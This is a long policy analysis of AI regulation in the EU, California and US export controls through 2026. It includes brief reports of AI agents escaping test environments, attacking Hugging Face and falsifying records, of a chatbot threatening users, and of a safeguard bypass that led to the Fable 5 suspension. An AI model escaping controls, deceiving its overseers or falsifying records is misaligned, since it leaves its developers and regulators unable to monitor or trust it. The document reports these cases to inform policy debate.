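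Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the risk model. If the main danger is that AI will help a novice make a biological weapon, the level of ability that matters stays roughly the same, and the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If the main danger is unknown abilities in the newest models, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", which favours the second view. The Commission does this by delegated act, which is quicker than new legislation, though Parliament and national governments can object. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, but does not specify what measurement would require one.

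Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that regulators can keep compute thresholds up to date. They would instead regulate large developers, identified for example by their annual spending on AI research. This would cover risks from a company's internal work and from combinations of models, which a count of one model's training operations can't measure. It could still miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. American legislators have mostly kept compute thresholds, including in bills to pause frontier AI. California's vetoed 2024 bill set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

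### Postponing the high-risk duties

The Act's high-risk list covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. AI safety components in products that already need independent safety checks, such as medical devices, also count as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that they comply before selling a high-risk system. A provider of a listed system can avoid most of these duties by documenting that the system poses no significant risk of harm.

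Legislators had some evidence of harm from these uses. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Cases like this show that the harm can happen, but not how often AI causes it in schools, banks or police forces, or how much of it the new duties would prevent.

Most of the duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the Act, proposed delaying them until technical standards and other guidance were ready, with final deadlines in case these were late. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. Parliament adopted the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and they took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

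| High-risk AI | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain the postponement. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and many member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities and assessment systems. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would make the rules hard to apply and could raise costs significantly. They did not cite new evidence that the listed uses were safer than they had thought in 2024.

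Competitiveness was another motive. The Commission presented the proposal as part of a programme to strengthen the European economy and reduce regulatory burdens. Companies had also complained, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, that some duties were too complex for the risk involved. Although this complaint concerned risk, legislators did not use any measurement of risk to justify the delay.

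The Omnibus relaxed some rules because the institutions needed to apply them were late, but it tightened another in response to evidence of harm. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes had spread since 2024, and legislators cited their widespread use when they banned AI systems that produce such images without consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

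EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the outcome weakens the Act, encourages industry lobbying and sets a dangerous precedent for reopening other digital laws. It also objects to how legislators added the new bans, since the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. The concern about precedent is reasonable because companies help write technical standards, so some of those who benefit from a delay can influence how long the standards take. The amended law urges the Commission to have support ready in time, but if the standards are late again, the argument for another delay will be just as strong in 2027.

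Still, if the duties had started on time, companies would have had to pay for compliance without knowing what counted as compliance, and some countries would have had no working authority to check the results. The rules for general-purpose models avoided much of this problem because independent experts had finished a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which gave companies a way to show they complied.

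Legislators' claim that the amendments would not lower the level of protection is hard to accept for the period of the delay, and some effects will last longer. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A 16-month postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to launch systems that may stay outside the rules for years. Legislators could easily reverse the delay in law, but its effect on products already on sale would be much harder to undo.

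### What the Commission can demand

The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. They started to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

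The Commission used to rely on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now order a provider to give access and specify the technical means and the deadline. The law firm CMS noted that under the draft rules this could include a model's source code and weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour. Such access could give officials much better evidence than a company's own reports, but it would also create another place from which someone could steal a model.

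The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

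etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the safety requests followed incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, and that the Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing advanced models. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) links those replies to safety and security rather than training data, so accounts differ on how many companies had to answer the safety questions. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law, and the Commission had not announced any breach.

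Whether the Act covers such incidents is also disputed. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that models used only for internal research, and tests run before a model goes on sale, generally fall outside it. That would leave a large gap, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested internally. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If Huijts is right, the Commission may have the least access to evidence about the models the compute threshold was meant to identify early.

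### Reviews that may come before the data

The Act has several features of planned adaptation. Under the 2024 text of the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must assess every year whether to change the high-risk list or the prohibited practices. It must also report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the high-risk categories need extending. Officials will be able to draw on incident reports, model evaluations and a panel of 60 independent experts. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

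Officials should learn more from these sources about general-purpose models than about high-risk uses. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, but only once the law treats those systems as high-risk, so the Omnibus also postponed the collection of that evidence. If the reporting date stays the same, the 2028 report will be due eight months after these duties begin for AI in hiring, credit and policing, and on the day they begin for AI in regulated products.

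The Omnibus allows companies to test more kinds of high-risk systems in real conditions under safeguards. This could fill part of the gap, depending on what the companies have to measure and publish. EDRi lists the changes to real-world testing among those that weaken the Act. A trial designed only to help a product reach the market may provide little evidence of how often the product harms the people it assesses.

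## California: from a vetoed safety bill to disclosure rules

California is home to many of the leading AI companies, so its laws can affect frontier models used anywhere in the world. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to disclose how they manage such risks. Between the veto and the signing, researchers argued about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts.

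### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol and show it to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down any model they directly controlled;
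- pass an outside audit every year;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The most demanding duty came at release. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a developer could not put a model to commercial or public use if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main critical harms were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
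- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

These correspond roughly to the biological, cyber and loss-of-control models discussed earlier. In 2024 there was less evidence for all three than there is now. The bill did not give a probability for any of the harms or specify how large a risk would be unreasonable.

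SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The exclusion was meant to hold developers responsible only for what their models added, but its scope was uncertain. *my takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the "ordinary person" of American injury law tends to know very little. A developer might therefore have been liable for harm from information its model repeated from a specialist textbook.

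### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

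Newsom objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and mentioned work already under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. He still agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

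In his veto message, Newsom gave no evidence that the harms the bill addressed were unlikely, and he did not say what finding would have changed his mind. His objection that the bill ignored where AI is used also fits these harms poorly, because whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on what it can do, not on who its usual customers are. He stressed the need for adaptability, but the bill would have let a state agency update the compute threshold starting in 2027.

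Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that Newsom had criticised it both for going too far and for not going far enough. He denied that it lacked an empirical basis, saying that some of the leading minds in AI had helped write it. Their involvement shows that the bill was drafted by well-informed people, but the measurements are still missing.

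When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that he would work with leading researchers on the analysis he wanted, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). One of them was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill and whose start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, Fortune (2024) reported. Supporters of the bill thus had some reason to expect a report that favoured the industry.

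### How much evidence should come first?

Five days before the veto, Li and 16 other researchers made a general case for waiting in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that lawmakers should hold evidence of a risk to a high standard before adopting "highly committal policy", because major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks it was meant to address.

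They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The biology trial described earlier measured this, and its inconclusive main result shows that a high standard may be hard to meet.

In the meantime, Li and her co-authors recommended more research, early-warning systems, reports of harm after release, and greater transparency, possibly with a register of capable models. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would set out which policies to adopt if certain conditions were met, such as a model gaining a specific ability. People who disagree about whether AI will ever gain that ability could still agree in advance on what to do if it does. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, noted that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that many AI safety researchers favour.

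Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, took a harder line. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, he argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. His firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. Taken literally, his rule would also delay new reporting duties, which might provide the understanding he asks for.

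In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) centred their reply on that circularity. They first claim that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure. It is easier to stop a model from making openly prejudiced statements than to detect subtler bias in how it describes people. Unprecedented disasters also leave no record until they happen, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

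Companies also have a legal reason not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help someone sue the company. So if companies can choose what to record, the evidence a legislature is waiting for may never be written down.

They conclude from this that the right standard of evidence depends on the type of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and a lack of scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them keep records. A lack of understanding is a reason to adopt process rules, because they help to provide that understanding. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, grouped here by purpose.

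| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Build expertise in government | A national AI governance institute |
| Find out what exists | Registration of frontier systems; basic facts and intended uses; records of computing resources |
| Look for risks | Internal risk assessments; independent assessments; monitoring after release; incident reports |
| Record what developers do about them | Plans to reduce risks; security measures; shutdown procedures |
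| Let others check | Published documents, with redactions; powers for courts to compare a developer's documents with its competitors'; whistleblower protection; labels on AI-generated content |

By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15. The United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute.

Casper and colleagues argue that such rules impose little burden, because a company wrongly caught by a compute threshold only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which take time and require access to valuable models. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that the information could lead to stricter rules later, but reply that legislators would then be acting on what they had learned, which is the aim of evidence-based policy.

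Their historical argument is weaker. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with campaigns to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. All four hazards were real, so the comparison shows that industries sometimes exploit uncertainty, not that demands for evidence are usually wrong. Someone who looked only at saccharin and irradiated food would draw the opposite lesson. Casper and colleagues also criticise five of the earlier article's 17 authors, including Li, for not disclosing their ties to AI companies. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not weaken the argument for a high standard of evidence.

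The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Li's group applied the high standard only to highly committal policy, and Casper's group accepts that uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules. Both want more transparency and incident reporting. By July 2025, many of Li's group had moved closer to Casper's position. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote that policy must also help generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to speed up that work.

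The two groups still differ on timing. In 2024 Li's group wanted further study of which companies should disclose what, while Casper's group would start requiring documents immediately. Neither group says exactly how much evidence would justify a substantive rule.

SB 1047's requirements for protocols, audits and incident reports were mostly process regulation, while its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was substantive. Newsom's demand for evidence was a much better argument against the ban than against the reports, but his veto blocked both.

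### The California Report

The group that Newsom had asked for advice published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote it on behalf of Li, Jennifer Chayes (a computer scientist) and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (a legal scholar), who led the group. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

They defined evidence more broadly than Newsom's message might suggest, accepting simulations, adversarial tests, historical comparisons and reasoning from theory as well as observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They still recommended focusing on marginal risk, and acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether the most serious dangers were decades or months away.

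Their three main historical comparisons were about acting too late:

- The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count connected machines, but it spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Fixing the underlying weaknesses became harder as more people came to depend on the network.
- Tobacco companies had their own research on the harm from smoking but publicly emphasised doubt. The first American warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous".
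- Oil companies' scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while the companies called such forecasts speculative.

The working group drew a different lesson from each: build in safety early, make companies disclose what they know, and have someone independent check it. The group also gave shorter examples of regulation that worked, including seat belts. The history supports disclosure fairly well, because in two of the three cases companies had useful evidence that the public lacked. But none of the group's cases was a false alarm, so they cannot show how often early action would be a mistake. Some commenters on the draft noticed that false alarms were missing and asked for examples of policy failures.

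The working group found large gaps in what AI companies disclose. It cited a 2024 index in which developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about the effects of their models in use. The group wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models, because companies' terms of service often forbid such testing. For incident reporting, it suggested starting with a narrow definition of an incident, with reports mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It warned that even mandatory reporting systems in other fields miss many events, and that too many trivial reports can hide the important ones.

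The working group concluded that the evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This evidence still concerned the early steps of the risk models, but some of it was the sort of capability trend that Newsom had asked for.

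### What SB 53 took from the report

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law "adopts key elements" of the working group's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis describes the law as much narrower than SB 1047. The table compares the group's advice with the law.

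| Subject | The working group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose how they assess and reduce risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year |
| Tests before release | Developers should disclose the tests and how independent any outside testers were | Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and any role for outside evaluators |
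| Outside assessment | Independent checks, with legal protection for researchers | No duty to hire an assessor and no such protection |
| Use inside the company | Oversight should cover it | Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Covers serious dangers, but only for employees who work on safety risks |
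| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Thresholds | Do not rely on compute alone, and keep thresholds up to date | Compute and revenue, with a yearly review of the definitions |

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes promises that used to be voluntary enforceable, although the company still decides what to promise. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

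SB 53 keeps a marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is clearer than SB 1047's "ordinary person" wording. But a beginner may benefit more from help with a failed experiment than from new facts, and this exclusion leaves unclear how a company should count that help.

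According to Counsel Stack, SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The working group had warned that company size could be a poor guide, and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. DeepSeek's R1 would fall outside the law on compute alone, since the earlier estimate for its underlying model is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Legislators wrote in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this may require further legislation.

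The provision for updating the definitions follows the working group most closely. Every year from 2027, the California Department of Technology must review new evidence and recommend any changes. As the working group recommended, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the measurement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. This is a weaker form of planned adaptation than the EU's or SB 1047's, because the department can only advise and the legislature has to pass a new law to change the threshold.

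### What the disclosures have produced so far

The law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model. The state also receives, in confidence, incident reports and summaries of risks from models used inside companies. Its first aggregated, anonymised public reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints are not due until 1 January 2027, when the first recommendations on definitions are also due. Officials may pass individual reports to legislators earlier, but the public has had no official count of incidents with which to judge the law's first nine months.

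SB 53 has therefore influenced later legislation more through its wording than its data. New York revised its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, to follow California's approach. The RAISE Act takes effect the day California's first reports are due.

Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, address independent assessment, the main gap between SB 53 and the working group's advice. SB 813 originally would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and follow standards of conduct. Legislators introduced both bills in February 2025, more than ten months before SB 53 took effect, so the disclosures SB 53 requires cannot have prompted them and could at most have influenced amendments made in 2026.

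The definition of a reportable incident may limit what the state learns. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen or tampered-with model weights, deaths or injuries after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. An incident without harm is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

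The attack on Hugging Face shows how much judgement this leaves to companies. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would be reportable only as deception. Some agents falsified records, in a test meant to measure hacking skill rather than provoke deceit. It is debatable whether their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer has to decide that first. A narrow definition keeps out trivial reports, as the working group wanted, but it may also exclude near misses that would help test risk models. Aviation safety improved partly because pilots report near misses.

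### Can disclosure prevent a catastrophe?

Critics of disclosure rules object that reporting a danger does not stop it. SB 53 does not let California block the release of a dangerous model, and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is long if a model is already helping someone attack a power grid. The working group acknowledged a related worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents but change nothing else. It also concluded from the history of tobacco that disclosure without independent checks is not enough.

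Supporters reply that disclosure costs companies little and is useful even if the danger proves imaginary. Companies already produce much of the information for themselves, and they don't have to stop a project while the state reads it. If the rules turn out to be pointless, the legislature can easily repeal them, and they won't have driven a product off the market.

Both sides can be right, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, for an expected loss of $1 billion. Disclosure that costs companies $20 million a year would pay for itself if it led someone to prevent one such catastrophe in 50, but $980 million of the expected loss would remain. A rule like SB 1047's release ban would be worth up to $500 million a year if it prevented half of them.

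If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, the expected loss falls to $10 million. The release ban is then worth only $5 million, and disclosure costs more than the harm it could directly prevent. Disclosure would be worthwhile only if it also improved later decisions enough to make up the difference, for example by showing that legislators can safely decide against a stricter rule.

That benefit depends on someone using the reports. Neither SB 53 nor the working group's report specifies a finding that would lead California to restrict a model, although Li's group had proposed a blueprint for doing so in 2024. Companies' frameworks contain thresholds for extra safeguards, but the companies set those thresholds themselves. Without a public threshold, legislators who receive an alarming report in 2027 may have better data but repeat the argument about evidence that they had over SB 1047.

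## US export controls on AI: a withdrawn rule and an 18-day suspension

SB 53 does not let California take a dangerous model off the market. In June 2026, the federal government took two Anthropic models off the market with an export control order that lasted 18 days. Export controls require a company to get a licence before supplying certain technology to foreigners. A year earlier, the same administration had withdrawn a much broader set of export controls on AI because it considered them too burdensome.

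### A rule withdrawn two days before it applied

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), expanded existing controls on advanced chips and added what the law firm Steptoe (2025) describes as the first export controls on model weights. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later used, but not models whose weights anyone can download.

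The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, Japan, Taiwan | Few limits |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Switzerland | Licences for large orders, with a cap on most sales to each country of about 50,000 top chips over three years |
| Countries under US arms embargoes | China, Russia | Almost none |

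In the risk model behind the rule, a hostile state obtains advanced chips or weights, perhaps through a third country, and uses them to build or run powerful AI. It then uses the AI for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. There was good evidence that smugglers were getting American chips into China, and that more computing power generally produced more capable models. The last step, the use of AI for these purposes, was still mostly an assumption. BIS judged the controls "necessary to protect U.S. national security" without estimating how much harm they would prevent.

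Companies had 120 days to prepare, until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It cited no new evidence that the danger was smaller than the previous administration had thought. It also strengthened other chip controls that day, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), so it seems to have rejected the remedy rather than the whole risk model.

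A few days after BIS published the rule, DeepSeek released R1, whose underlying model had used about a thirtieth of the compute that would have triggered the control on weights. This was a reason to doubt the threshold, but BIS did not mention it. Withdrawing the rule before anyone had to comply caused little disruption, but nobody learned whether the tiers would have kept chips away from hostile states. BIS promised a replacement without giving a date.

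### From voluntary testing to a compulsory licence

Officials became more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The White House soon asked the company not to expand access further. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a release and no concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused the request.

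Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to agree that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that a dispute over access to Mythos made relations worse. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such link.

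On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing. The order also gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI's hacking ability and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, this work was almost certainly unfinished on 12 June, when the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory licence on two models.

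### Eighteen days in June

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. The dates below come from Herrera and Nolan and from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
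| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | Officials press Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The order arrives soon after 5 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models are offline |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
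| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected. A source at Anthropic also said officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. Officials say they had already spent hours that day asking Anthropic to act.

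### How a limit on foreigners shut out everyone

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. To send one, the department must find that the activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. It has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Officials can act within hours because they don't have to consult the public or write a general rule first.

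The letter to Anthropic was far broader than usual, requiring a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A French engineer in San Francisco would therefore need a licence, even if she worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting out everyone, including Americans.

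Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The department's powers were not designed for publicly available AI systems, especially when users only send requests to a model on the company's computers. The diffusion rule had controlled model weights, which Fable 5's users never received. Bullock also raised a free speech problem, since American courts have treated published code as protected speech. No court ruled on these objections before the government lifted the order.

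### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon's researchers found that they could get Fable 5 to provide cybersecurity help that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this failure mattered.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also demonstrated how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and Anthropic said all eight of the other models tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025. If this is right, attackers could already get elsewhere everything the bypass gave them, so its marginal risk was close to zero. But these results come from the company being regulated, which had a great deal of money at stake.

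Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and reached a similar view. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the model had done the kind of work defenders need. Her view is useful outside evidence, although Anthropic gave her the report.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, gave the administration's account the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote in the post, quoted by New Kerala (2026). Sacks said the government had then acted reluctantly. He thought a bypass that let people operate a "cyber weapon" was hard to dismiss, since Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as one.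 He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

The government may also have had unpublished evidence. Forecast International cites a report that officials told Amodei the National Security Agency had verified the bypass. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the bypass. Axios reported that at least five other companies had contacted officials by the morning of 12 June, but what they said is not public.

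Both sides could be right about their own evidence. Anthropic measured what this bypass had produced, while officials worried about what a better one might unlock in the underlying model. One harmless bypass is little evidence that the next will be harmless. Anthropic did have some evidence about stronger bypasses. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and that none had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

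An official told Axios that the administration singled out Fable 5 because other models fell short of Mythos's abilities. That would justify treating a failure in Fable 5's safeguards more seriously than the same failure in a weaker model. But it doesn't show that this failure gave anyone access to those abilities, which was the disputed step in the risk model.

### Validation or negotiation?

The suspension of Anthropic's models ended after the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

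Anthropic also made several commitments:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them;
- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and misuse;
- provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented similar promises as part of the deal, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes him as saying the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

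Some of this was validation, because researchers repeated the reported tasks, compared Fable 5 with other models and tested a repair. The government's testers were also independent of Anthropic. But if CAISI found even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its tests supported the company's original position at least as much as they justified the new classifier. Officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security specialists think is impossible for any current model. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic still expected people to find new bypasses, so the government must have accepted a lower standard.

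The commitments look like the result of negotiation. Promises of computing power for government research, for example, did not establish whether the bypass in Amazon's report was dangerous. Officials never published a test that Fable 5 had failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first, though only to approved American organisations. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access, but it also means a repair to Fable 5's safeguards cannot explain the whole decision. The public evidence suggests that testing helped both sides reach an agreement, but outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the government's estimate of the risk. Some news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but The Next Web considers that explanation unconfirmed.

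### Costs to users and defenders

Fable 5 had been available for less than four days, but Anthropic said it had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that French politicians took the shutdown as proof that Europe depends too heavily on technology another government can switch off.

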